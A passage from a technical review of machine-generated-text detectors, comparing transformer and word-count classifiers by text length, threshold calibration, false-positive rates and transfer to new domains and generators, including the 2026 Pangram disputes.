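
| Classifier | 64 characters | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.761 | 0.774 |
| RoBERTa, regular | 0.557 | 0.686 | 0.777 | 0.918 |
| RoBERTa, trained on short excerpts | 0.775 | 0.829 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
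| Qwen2.5, regular | 0.454 | 0.844 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on short excerpts | 0.923 | 0.948 | 0.985 | 0.991 |

At 64 characters, training on short excerpts raised RoBERTa's score by 21.9 points and Qwen2.5's by 46.8. It improved RoBERTa's score at every length but lowered Qwen2.5's on longer texts, from 1.000 to 0.943 on ordinary full-length texts.

Wang and colleagues report that extra length helps little beyond about 500 characters. The regular Qwen2.5 gained 39.0 points from 64 to 128 characters, 14.5 from 128 to 256 and 1.1 from 256 to 512, and it made no errors at 512. The regular RoBERTa still gained 14 points from 256 to 512. The gains therefore levelled off because the best detector had no errors left, and a weaker detector could keep improving on longer texts.

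Some of the improvement from short training may come from a change in the decision threshold. Giving every text the same label would score 0.333 on these balanced sets, so the regular Qwen2.5's 0.454 suggests that it assigned most short texts to one class. It may still have ranked the texts fairly well. Computing the AUC for each length would show whether it did.

Results for Kazakh make this more plausible. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* compared a detector trained with length matching and short excerpts to one trained without them, after giving each a threshold suited to 50-word texts. With these thresholds, the special training did not help. The detector trained without it caught 79.4% of 50-word machine excerpts, while the one trained with it caught 67.3%, at almost the same false-positive rate.

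*DetectRL* (2024) varied training length and test length separately. Detectors trained on labelled texts of 160 to 180 words improved quickly as test texts approached that length, then got slightly worse on longer ones. When the test texts were instead fixed at 160 to 180 words, these detectors did about equally well whether they were trained on texts of 60 to 80 words or on longer ones.

### Whether the transformer's lead grows or shrinks

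A simple model shows that the lead can do either. Suppose that accuracy follows the square-root pattern and that the transformer gets twice as much separation from each text, measured in standard deviations. If Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre, the accuracies might be Φ(0.1√n) for word counts and Φ(0.2√n) for the transformer on texts of n words:

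| Words | Word counts | Transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.9% | 65.5% | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 62.4% | 73.6% | 11.2 points |
| 25 | 69.1% | 84.1% | 15.0 points |
| 50 | 76.0% | 92.1% | 16.1 points |
| 100 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 13.6 points |
| 400 | 97.7% | 100.0% | 2.3 points |

The transformer's accuracy gain over the simple classifier is small on very long texts because both are nearly perfect, and on very short ones because both are close to guessing. The gain peaks at a length in between, which depends on the generator, the kind of text and the two classifiers.

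OpenAI's 2019 results fit the part of this pattern in which the gain grows as texts get shorter. On documents of 500 characters, or a little over 100 tokens, Clark and colleagues' word-count baseline was about 15% less accurate than on longer ones, while RoBERTa lost only about five points. RoBERTa's lead therefore grew by roughly ten points, although the two classifiers were tested in separate experiments.

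Chakraborty and colleagues also measured both kinds of detector on news and Wikipedia passages of several lengths. All of the detectors did better on longer passages. The transformers were OpenAI's ready-made detectors, while the TF-IDF classifiers were trained on the passages themselves, so we can infer little about the effect of classifier type from the gap between their results.

Wang and colleagues ran token counts and transformers on the same texts at each length, which allows a more direct comparison. The table shows each transformer's lead over token counts in points of macro-F1:

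| Transformer | 64 characters | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, regular | −13 | −2 | 2 | 14 |
| RoBERTa, trained on short excerpts | 9 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5, regular | −23 | 14 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on short excerpts | 24 | 24 | 22 | 22 |

The short-trained RoBERTa's lead shrank from 15 points to 9 as texts got shorter, while the short-trained Qwen2.5's stayed between 22 and 24 points. The regular versions of both models were less accurate than token counts on the shortest texts. Researchers who tested only the regular RoBERTa could have concluded that transformers are useless below 128 characters, when the main problem was how that model had been trained.

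The token-count method is cruder than logistic regression, so a stronger baseline would probably reduce all of the transformer's leads and might change how they vary with text length. On current evidence, the transformer's lead can widen or narrow on shorter texts, so a gain measured on long passages may not hold for tweets.

### How to run the test

A researcher can measure the gain at each length with an existing dataset of longer texts:

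1. Keep only texts that reach the longest length in the test, say 200 words, and split them into training, validation and test sets. Every text then appears at every length, and differences in subject or genre can't produce the curve.
2. Cut each text to 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 words, treating both classes in the same way. Cutting at the ends of sentences looks more natural but leaves lengths uneven, so the human and machine texts need another length check afterwards.
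3. Train the word-count classifier and the transformer separately at each length, and tune both on validation texts of that length. This comes closest to measuring how much evidence each can use.
4. Train both again on a mixture of all the lengths, which is closer to how a single detector would work in practice. Testing the 200-word versions on the shorter texts as well shows how much accuracy is lost through unfamiliar length.
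5. Repeat the transformer's training with several random seeds. For each length, report accuracy, AUC, the gain and its 95% range.

AUC matters here because a detector's default threshold can work well at one text length and poorly at another. Ippolito and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier for each length, but those for top-k and untruncated sampling still favoured one class more strongly as passages got longer.

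The test set also needs to be fairly large. If one classifier is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the texts, the accuracy gain has a margin of error of about four percentage points with 500 test texts and two with 2,000. The change in the gain from one length to another can be even more uncertain.

Accuracy should be reported separately for each text length, because a pooled figure depends on the mix of lengths in the test set. Suppose a detector is 60% accurate on 20-word texts and 95% accurate on 200-word texts. Its overall accuracy is 77.5% if the two lengths are equally common and 88% if four-fifths of the texts are long. A user can't tell from either figure how far to trust the detector on a tweet.

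Finally, a separate test on complete short posts, with human and machine posts matched in length, would show whether the results for shortened texts also apply to posts that were short to begin with.

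## Setting a threshold for short texts

A detector can label most short texts correctly and still flag many human ones as machine-written. Ozaman, in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, fine-tuned the transformer mDeBERTa to detect machine-written Kazakh. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 99.5% of machine excerpts of 50 words but also flagged 24.4% of human ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be about 88%, and 98% of its errors would be false positives. On full passages, the same threshold flagged 7.6% of human texts. The detector ranked those passages almost perfectly (AUC 0.998), so most of these false positives came from a badly placed threshold.

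### Why the false-positive rate changes with length

Janga and Zhan, in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive what happens when someone sets a threshold on long texts and applies it to short ones. They consider detectors that average a score over a text's tokens. As in the minimum-length formula, μ_H and σ_H are the mean and standard deviation of human token scores, and ρ allows for dependence between tokens. The average over n tokens then has a standard deviation of

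σ_H / √(ρn)

To get a chosen false-positive rate on texts of n₀ tokens, the threshold must be z standard deviations above the human mean:

threshold = μ_H + z × σ_H / √(ρn₀)

Here z is 2.33 for a rate of 1% and 1.64 for 5%. On shorter texts the threshold is just as far from the mean, but the averages are more spread out, so more of them exceed it. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation at n tokens gives z√(n/n₀). If the averages follow a bell curve, then

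false-positive rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

The token scores' standard deviation and ρ both cancel out. Only the ratio of the lengths matters:

| Length compared with n₀ | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold set for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Half | 5.0% | 12.2% |
| A quarter | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| A twentieth | 30.1% | 35.7% |

Janga and Zhan checked the formula on artificial scores. A threshold set to flag 1% of human texts at 200 tokens flagged 29.5% of them at 10 tokens, close to the predicted 30.1%. The share of machine texts flagged fell only from 61.0% to 52.5%, so someone who tested the detector on machine texts alone would hardly notice the problem.

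### Opposite changes in two real detectors

The formula assumes that the average human score doesn't depend on length. If the average does change, the formula becomes

1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀) + √(ρn) × (μ_H(n₀) − μ_H(n)) / σ_H)

where μ_H(n) is the human mean at n tokens. A lower mean on short texts reduces the false-positive rate, because human scores move away from the threshold.

Janga and Zhan found both patterns in real detectors. Their human texts came from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, wrote passages on the same topics. They cut every text to its first 10 to 200 tokens. One detector, log-likelihood, averages the logarithms of the probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to the tokens. Another, Binoculars, compares the predictions of two versions of Falcon-7B.

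The first two columns of results below use a single threshold, set for 5% false positives at 200 tokens. The last two use a separate threshold for each length, also set for 5% false positives.

| Tokens | Log-likelihood: human texts flagged | Binoculars: human texts flagged | Log-likelihood: machine texts caught | Binoculars: machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 29.4% | 3.7% | 10.5% |
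| 20 | 1.3% | 24.0% | 5.1% | 13.0% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 21.9% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 16.7% | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 19.1% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 6.8% | 36.3% | 59.1% |

GPT-2 has little context for the opening words of a text, so it tends to give them low probabilities. The average log-likelihood of human texts is therefore lower at 10 tokens (−5.48) than at 200 (−3.46). The threshold set at 200 tokens is −3.46 + 1.64 × 0.42 = −2.77, where 0.42 is the standard deviation of the texts' scores. At 10 tokens, that threshold is about two standard deviations above the human mean. A bell curve puts about 2.4% of human texts above it, but the measured rate was 1.0%. The same calculation puts only about 1% of machine texts above the threshold, so at this length the detector flags few human texts but also misses almost all machine texts.

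The average human Binoculars score stays at 0.899 at every length. The score is a ratio of two measures of surprise, and missing context probably raises both. Because only the spread of scores changes with length, the simpler formula applies. It predicts a false positive rate of 36% at 10 tokens. The measured rate is lower, at 29.4%, because the spread grew less than the square-root rule predicts.

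Length doesn't explain everything in the table, since Binoculars flagged more human texts at 100 tokens than at 50, the reverse of what the formula predicts. News supplied a third of the passages at the shorter lengths but only 2.5% at 200 tokens, because few articles were long enough. The single threshold therefore came from a different mix of texts than the one at the shorter lengths. The mix also helps Binoculars at 200 tokens, where weighting the three kinds of text equally would lower its result from 59.1% to about 54%.

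### A separate threshold for each length

The remedy is to set each threshold using human texts of the same length as those being tested. If a researcher has 99 human comments of about 50 tokens and wants a 5% false-positive rate, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. When a new human comment from the same source is added, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, five of which are above the threshold. The detector therefore has a 5% chance of flagging it, whatever the distribution of scores.

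In conformal calibration, the threshold for m human texts and a target false-positive rate of α is the score at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up and counted from the lowest score. Janga and Zhan used separate thresholds in 300 random splits of the data and found an average false-positive rate between 4.9% and 5.0% for every detector and length.

A threshold set from a single calibration sample can still miss the target false-positive rate. With 100 human texts of 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector's actual rate fell between 1.9% and 9.8% in 95% of samples. With 1,000 texts, the range narrowed to 4.2–6.4%. Setting any threshold for a 1% target takes at least 99 texts, and setting a dependable one takes many more.

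The length intervals must also be narrow for short texts. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all texts from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human texts at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100. Most of the false accusations therefore fall on the writers of the shortest texts, even though the average rate looks acceptable.

Separate thresholds for each length can also catch more machine texts, because a single threshold has to be strict enough for the lengths where human texts score highest and is therefore stricter than necessary at other lengths. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had earlier applied conformal thresholds by length to seven detectors. With false positives limited to 0.5%, Binoculars caught 84.3% of the machine texts in the paper's own dataset, up from 70.2% without length-specific thresholds. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector improved only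 from 43.6% to 45.5%. How much a detector gains depends on how strongly its scores vary with length.

### When to give no verdict

A well-calibrated detector can still be nearly useless on short texts. On 10-token texts, Binoculars detects 10.5% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate, only about twice as many as random flagging would.

The minimum-length formula from the previous section estimates how much text a detector needs. In Janga and Zhan's artificial data, both standard deviations are 1, the means differ by 0.25 and ρ is 0.54. For 1% false positives and 80% true positives, z₁ is 2.33 and z₂ is 0.84, so

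n = (2.33 + 0.84)² / (0.54 × 0.25²) ≈ 298 tokens

In simulation, 300 tokens was the shortest tested length at which the detector caught at least 80% of language-model texts. The simulated scores were built to satisfy the assumptions, so this result confirms only the algebra.

For real log-likelihood scores, the formula is at best a rough guide. It gives about 1,100 tokens for 80% true positives at 5% false positives when applied to scores measured at 200 tokens, but about 6,000 when applied to scores measured at 10 tokens. The estimates differ because the formula doesn't account for changes in the means and spreads with length.

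Janga and Zhan therefore measure what a detector can do at each length and add a rule for withholding verdicts:

1. Set the threshold for that length on human texts.
2. Apply it to separate machine texts of the same length and calculate the true-positive rate with its 95% range.
3. If the top of the range is below a chosen minimum, report "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text of that length.

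With a minimum of 80%, none of the three detectors would give a verdict on texts of up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars would, and only at 200 tokens. With a minimum of 30%, all three would give a verdict at 200 tokens, including log-rank, which scores each token by its place in GPT-2's list of likely next tokens.

The rule depends only on length, so it doesn't change the false-positive rate among the texts that still get a verdict. Withholding verdicts on borderline scores could change that rate.

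Comparing the top of the 95% range with the required minimum makes it easier for a weak detector to pass when test data are scarce. If a detector catches one machine text out of ten, its range extends to about 45%, so it would pass a 30% minimum. Requiring the bottom of the range to meet the minimum would be safer for the people whose texts the detector classifies.

### What carries over to transformer classifiers

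Calibrating the threshold by text length works for both a transformer and a word-count classifier, since it needs only their scores on human texts. To compare the two fairly on short texts, a researcher can set each classifier's threshold at every length to give the same false-positive rate, then compare the share of machine texts each detects.

The two formulas may not hold for a fine-tuned transformer, which gives one score to the whole text instead of averaging scores over tokens. Janga and Zhan did not test a trained classifier, but Ozaman's results show how far off the first formula can be. Human passages in the Kazakh collection had a median length of 175 words. By that formula, a threshold that flags 1% of the full passages should flag about 11% of 50-word excerpts. The actual rate was 1.0% for the plain mDeBERTa and 5.6% for a version trained on additional texts in Latin script and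 with lookalike letters. The change depended on how the model had been trained, so it has to be measured.

For a version trained with matched lengths, using a threshold specific to 50-word texts reduced false positives on those excerpts from 3.6% to 1.3%, but it also reduced the share of machine excerpts detected from 94.2% to 67.3%.

Strict thresholds can also be unstable for fine-tuned transformers. These models often give scores very close to 1, so a 1% threshold may depend on a few human texts with extreme scores. Ozaman's detector caught between 32.4% and 99.7% of machine texts at its calibrated threshold when trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. Averaging the probabilities from three training runs reduced this instability.

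### How many flags are right

Even a threshold that works as intended can produce mostly wrong flags if machine texts are rare. Suppose a site has 10,000 comments of 50 tokens, of which 1,000 are machine-written. Binoculars, with 5% false positives and 21.6% true positives, gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine comments | 216 | 784 | 1,000 |
| Human comments | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
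| All | 666 | 9,334 | 10,000 |

Only 216 of the 666 flags are right, or about a third. Accuracy is 87.7%, less than the 90% from calling every comment human.

The odds that a flagged text is machine-written are

odds after the flag = odds before × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

Here the odds before the flag are 1,000 to 9,000, or 1 to 9. The flag multiplies them by 21.6 / 5 = 4.3, giving 4.3 to 9. The result depends heavily on how common machine texts are. With Binoculars at a 5% false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right would be:

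| Machine-written share of all texts | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| 10% | 19% | 32% | 57% |
| 50% | 68% | 81% | 92% |

Some detectors do far better. Pangram's measured error rates on passages under 50 words imply that a flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by about 82. At that rate, 90% of its flags would be right if 10% of the texts were machine-written, and 45% would be right if only 1% were.

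A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags, not the chance that a flag is wrong. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026) misreads Pangram's advertised rate of 1 in 10,000 as the chance that a flagged text is human. At that rate, if one text in 1,000 is machine-written and Pangram catches nearly all of those, about one flag in 11 would be wrong.

Uncertainty in the false-positive rate also matters. Ozaman estimates that 82.9% of the final Kazakh detector's flags would be right if 5% of texts were machine-written. If the detector's false-positive rate were at the upper end of its 95% range, only 62% would be right.

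### The dispute over verdicts on single texts

In October 2026, the writer Vauhini Vara alleged that a language model had generated "The Blue Fighter", the story that won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza the Caine Prize. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reported in December that Kundizeza had been cleared. All the authors accused in that year's literary scandals over AI were nonwhite, which raised questions about bias.

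In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) responded to the allegation by explaining why a detector's high accuracy doesn't prove who wrote a particular text. Readers need both the false positive rate and the false negative rate, and Bender criticises Pangram for publishing case studies that give only one. In one, Pangram flagged 998 of 1,000 texts from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the company called 99.80% accuracy. In another, it flagged none of 25,996 student essays.

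Bender considers the perfect result suspect, because test texts may have leaked into the training data. If they didn't, and the essays count as independent tests, the actual false-positive rate on such essays is probably below about 0.012%. That would be strong evidence about student essays, but not about 50-token comments.

Defenders of the detectors point to tests on writing from before language models were common. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) cites a sample of 150 *Pan African Review* articles from before 2024, none of which Pangram flagged. The share flagged then rose sharply in 2025 and 2026. This is evidence against the claim that Pangram mistakes careful African English for machine text, although 150 articles can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 2%. Requarth criticised Pangram in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* but, after consulting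 independent computer scientists, added a correction in April 2026 stating that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text from major models, even in short pieces.

Pangram claims even lower error rates than those measured, with 0.0041% false accusations and 0.34% missed AI text (Ronacher, *Interpreting Pangram*, 2026). But its chief executive, Max Spero, told NPR that the detector can make mistakes, particularly when there is little writing to evaluate (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026). The NPR report also describes a June 2026 study of four detectors in which Pangram was the most consistent. It identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI text, and in 37 of 40 that people had rewritten from AI text. These are true-positive rates, so they don't measure how often an accusation is false.

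A flag from a detector with a very low false-positive rate is strong evidence that a language model wrote the text, if that rate holds for texts of the same length and kind. But the accuracy figure doesn't account for how likely machine authorship was beforehand, and it doesn't cover texts that someone picked out because they looked suspicious.

Testing selected excerpts adds another risk. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer says a reader singled out one section of an essay and Pangram labelled it 100% AI with high confidence, though he says no language model wrote or edited any of it. If a detector wrongly flags 1.2% of short human excerpts and someone checks 20 excerpts by the same person, the chance of at least one false flag is about 21% if the errors are independent. When an accuser reports only the flagged excerpt, readers don't know about the other 19 tests.

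How much harm an error does also depends on what happens after a text is flagged. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that detectors could help overwhelmed editors if the editors check the findings, but that a suspect submission should end in rejection, "not an accusation". Ozaman recommends treating a flag as a reason for a conversation and never as proof.

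## Testing on new domains and new language models

Researchers measure an accuracy gain on one collection of texts, but a detector in practice is used on topics, genres and generators that the collection didn't contain. The transformer and the baseline may lose different amounts of accuracy on these, so the gain may change. The share of human texts that a threshold wrongly flags can also vary by domain. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, a single log-likelihood threshold for 50-token texts flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages but 0.8% of human-written news.

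### Changing one factor at a time

It is better to change only the genre, the generator or the decoding strategy in a test, because if all three change at once, nobody can tell which change caused a drop in accuracy. To test a change of genre, for example, a researcher can train on everything except reviews, then test on reviews written by people and by the generators used in training. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) tested new topics, new domains and newer generators separately, and its RoBERTa detector did worse under each change.

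The size of the loss can differ greatly between factors. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* trained RoBERTa on FAID, a benchmark of student theses and paper abstracts with three labels (human, machine and mixed), and tested it under four conditions:

| Test texts | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same domains and generators as in training | 93.7% | – |
| New generators | 92.7% | 1.0 point |
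| New domain (essays from an English-language test) | 72.7% | 21.0 points |
| New domain and new generators | 67.7% | 26.0 points |

Accuracy fell by a fifth on the new domain, but on new generators it fell by less than the variation between training runs. A test that changed both at once would have shown a 26-point loss, but not that the domain caused most of it.

These results cover only the transformer. To find out whether its gain survives, the baseline has to go through the same change:

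gain after the change = gain before + (baseline's loss − transformer's loss)

Suppose a transformer scores 90% on familiar texts and a word-count classifier scores 80%. If they score 75% and 72% on a new genre, the transformer's advantage shrinks from ten points to three.

The new texts may also be easier or harder than the old ones for any classifier. Training each classifier once on the old genre and once on the new, then testing both versions on the same texts, removes that difference. The threshold should be set on validation texts from the training domain and then kept fixed, as in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*. That paper also reports results for each domain and generator separately, so poor results on one are visible even when the average is good. Splitting by topic, described earlier, is a mild version of the same test.

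### New decoding strategies

A detector can fail even when the generator stays the same. Ippolito and colleagues trained BERT on GPT-2 text from one decoding strategy and tested it on the others, using the same human texts throughout:

| Trained on | Top-k test | Nucleus test | Untruncated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Nucleus | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Untruncated | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
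| Equal mix of all three | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

BERT's accuracy of 43.8% on two equally common classes is worse than guessing. It means BERT flagged human texts as machine-written about 12 percentage points more often than it flagged machine texts.

BERT's predicted probabilities confirm this. The version trained on top-k text gave an average machine probability of 60.9% on the top-k test and 14.5% on the untruncated one. Half the texts in each test are human and half are machine-generated. The machine half of the top-k test can't average more than 100%, so the human half must average at least 21.8%. The untruncated test uses the same human texts, so its machine half can average at most 7.2%. BERT therefore gave untruncated machine text a lower average machine probability than it gave human text.

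A likely reason is that top-k sampling overuses common words. BERT could learn to treat rare words as a sign of human writing, and then mistake untruncated GPT-2 text, which contains many of them, for human writing. A word-count classifier could easily make the same mistake, but Ippolito and colleagues didn't test theirs across sampling strategies, so the effect on the accuracy gain is unknown.

### What an AUC below 0.5 means

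Quaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa detector on social media posts from the MultiSocial benchmark. They also trained a new RoBERTa on posts in each language:

| Language | OpenAI's 2019 detector, AUC | Newly trained RoBERTa, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| German | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Russian | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Chinese | 0.45 | 0.85 |

An AUC of 0.34 means that the detector gives a random human post a higher machine score than a random machine post 66% of the time. Reversing the detector's scores would raise the German AUC to 0.66 but lower the Russian one to 0.30. A user would need labelled posts in each language to know when to reverse the scores, and could use those posts to train a better detector.

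With 500 test posts, guessing gives an AUC between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of samples. The English and Chinese results are therefore close to guessing, but the German ranking is reversed by more than chance would explain. Swapped output labels can't explain the reversal, because the same detector had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84 on abstracts, news, reviews and Reddit texts in the DetectRL benchmark. MultiSocial differs from OpenAI's training texts in genre, generator and, for three of the four sets, language, so we can't tell from the table which difference lowered the AUCs.

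### Which kind of classifier loses more

Either transformers or simple classifiers can lose more performance on new domains and new language models. Pretrained transformers have usually ranked unfamiliar texts better, but at a fixed threshold some flag far more human texts as machine-written.

Baidya and colleagues provide the most complete paired results. They trained classifiers on HC3 or on ELI5, which has answers by people and Mistral-7B, and tested each version on both. The simple classifiers used more than 60 style features, some of them computed with GPT-2. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, and the convolutional network looks at sequences of two to five tokens. These are the AUCs:

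| Classifier | ELI5 test, trained on ELI5 | ELI5 test, trained on HC3 | HC3 test, trained on HC3 | HC3 test, trained on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style features, logistic regression | 0.945 | 0.673 | 0.972 | 0.735 |
| Style features, XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.863 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| Convolutional network, no pretraining | 0.998 | 0.830 | 1.000 | 0.843 |
| DeBERTa | 0.953 | 0.876 | 0.991 | 0.889 |
| BERT | 0.994 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.908 |
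| RoBERTa | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.966 |

When the training and test texts came from the same dataset, RoBERTa had almost no advantage over XGBoost. When they came from different datasets, RoBERTa led by 0.111 on ELI5 and 0.062 on HC3. Testing only within each dataset would have missed this advantage.

The results are different at the default threshold of 0.5. The HC3-trained DeBERTa flagged about 85% of human answers on ELI5 and RoBERTa about 40%, judging by their average scores and accuracies. XGBoost flagged few human answers but missed about half of the machine ones. RoBERTa was still more accurate than XGBoost, at 80% against 73%, while DeBERTa's accuracy was only 57%. A school would probably prefer XGBoost's errors to RoBERTa's, because XGBoost wrongly flagged fewer human answers.

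The comparison tests a change of language model more than a change of domain, because about 69% of the HC3 questions come from the same Reddit forum as all the ELI5 questions. The two datasets may also share some human answers. The comparison includes no pure word-count classifier. The closest is the convolutional network, which learns short word sequences from the labelled texts alone, and its performance dropped far more than RoBERTa's.

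Baidya and colleagues also tested the HC3-trained transformers on text from five other open models. RoBERTa's AUC on HC3 questions stayed between 0.976 and 0.993. On ELI5 questions, ELECTRA, another pretrained transformer, scored between 0.910 and 0.968, while DeBERTa scored between 0.499 and 0.607. Which transformer is used can therefore matter as much as whether to use a transformer or a simple classifier.

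Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, found the opposite ordering. They trained RoBERTa and a logistic regression on arXiv abstracts from the M4 collection, then tested both on scientific abstracts from another dataset. The logistic regression used 14 features describing how highly a language model ranks each word of a text. RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.33, and the logistic regression's from 0.95 to 0.53.

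RoBERTa's sharp drop probably comes from the line-break fault in M4's arXiv abstracts, described earlier. Doughman and colleagues found that punctuation and whitespace were among RoBERTa's most important features. The logistic regression doesn't use line breaks directly, and its score also fell from 0.91 to 0.53 when they trained it on student essays instead, so simple classifiers can fail without that fault.

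In the comparison on short Reddit and Telegram messages described earlier, the AUC of both kinds of classifier fell by about 0.26 when they were tested on real bot tweets. A change of domain may also reduce accuracy more when texts are short. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which unfamiliar data lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 2% on full essays but by 13% on single sentences.

Larger benchmarks don't show that either type of classifier is clearly better. *MAGE* (2023) found that only Longformer, a transformer for long inputs, worked acceptably on text from unseen generators, and that no detector worked well on unseen domains. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found that classifiers using linguistic features did about as well as Longformer and FastText, a simple classifier that averages word vectors. When both the domain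 and the generator were new, the average macro-F1 of its feature classifiers ranged from 43.3% on SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia passages, to 81.1% on the scientific texts in SciGen. That 38-point difference is larger than almost any reported gain of one type of classifier over another.

### Features that change their meaning

A simple classifier fails on a new domain if a feature that indicated machine writing in training indicates human writing there. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, looked for such features in two datasets from 2025 contests. One is the PAN dataset described earlier, and the other, COLING, has shorter texts from many sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and arXiv. The researchers measured 38 linguistic features, kept the best 30 for each dataset and trained four classifiers, none of them a transformer.

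The table gives the F1 for machine texts. The last row gives the F1 from flagging every text as machine-written, estimated from the share of machine texts in each dataset.

| Classifier | Trained and tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained and tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
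| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| Flag every text | 78 | 77 | 77 | 78 |

The classifiers trained on PAN did no better on COLING than a rule that flags every text. Those trained on COLING kept their scores on PAN, and Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety may produce classifiers that generalise better. But those scores were barely above the same rule's on either dataset, and even on COLING the random forest flagged 74% of human texts (2,753 of 3,720).

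Several features point in opposite directions in the two datasets:

| Average | PAN, human | PAN, machine | COLING, human | COLING, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Modal verbs per 1,000 words | 15 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Discourse markers per text | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Flesch reading ease | 64.3 | 43.3 | 78.2 | 72.1 |

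A classifier trained on PAN would learn that modal verbs, such as "should", suggest a human author, but on COLING they suggest a machine. Discourse markers, such as "however", also switch direction between the two datasets, and adjusting for text length doesn't change that.

Other differences hold across datasets. Human texts are easier to read and vary more in sentence length than model texts in PAN, COLING and Ghostbuster. But the difference in reading ease shrinks from 21 points on PAN to six on COLING, so a threshold learned on one would not suit the other.

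A calculation error may explain some of the loss. The most important feature in the PAN model is the diversity of parts of speech, which Pudasaini and colleagues define as an entropy. Its average is about 2.3 on PAN and 12.0 on COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 different parts of speech, but English taggers distinguish a few dozen at most. The two datasets therefore seem to use different measures under the same name, which would cause errors when a classifier trained on one is tested on the other, even if the writing were identical.

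Pudasaini and colleagues also examined the random forest's errors on COLING:

| Text and verdict | Texts | Mean words | Median words | Median paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, correctly labelled | 967 | 421 | 212 | 17 |
| Human, wrongly flagged | 2,753 | 221 | 171 | 1 |
| Machine, correctly flagged | 6,141 | 243 | 198 | 1 |
| Machine, missed | 139 | 177 | 183 | 3 |

Misclassified texts were shorter on average. The most common length was 34 words among wrongly flagged human texts and 14 among missed machine texts. Pudasaini and colleagues recommend a minimum length for this reason. But median lengths differ much less than mean lengths, and the number of paragraphs, the model's most important feature, separates wrongly flagged human texts from correctly classified ones far more clearly than length does. Most tweets and comments have one paragraph, so this detector would tend to flag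 them regardless of who wrote them.

### How current the tested generators are

Pudasaini and colleagues also tested two of their classifiers on generators released after both datasets were compiled. The figures are the shares of machine texts missed:

| Generator | Texts | SVM trained on PAN | Random forest trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
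| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

Neither classifier did well on all three. This test had no human texts, so it can't show how many false positives came with the low miss rates. The random forest missed only 3.4%, which is unimpressive for a classifier that flagged three-quarters of the human texts in its own dataset.

These are the newest generators in any of the transfer tests here, and they are about a year old. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6 and Gemini 4. The ChatGPT answers in HC3 are about four years old, Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and GPT-2 from 2019. None of these tests compares a word-count classifier with a transformer on the models in use in late 2026. The small losses on new generators in FAID and HC3 suggest that some signals carry over between models, but the size of the gain on current models still needs to be measured.

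### Thirteen detectors on one kind of writing

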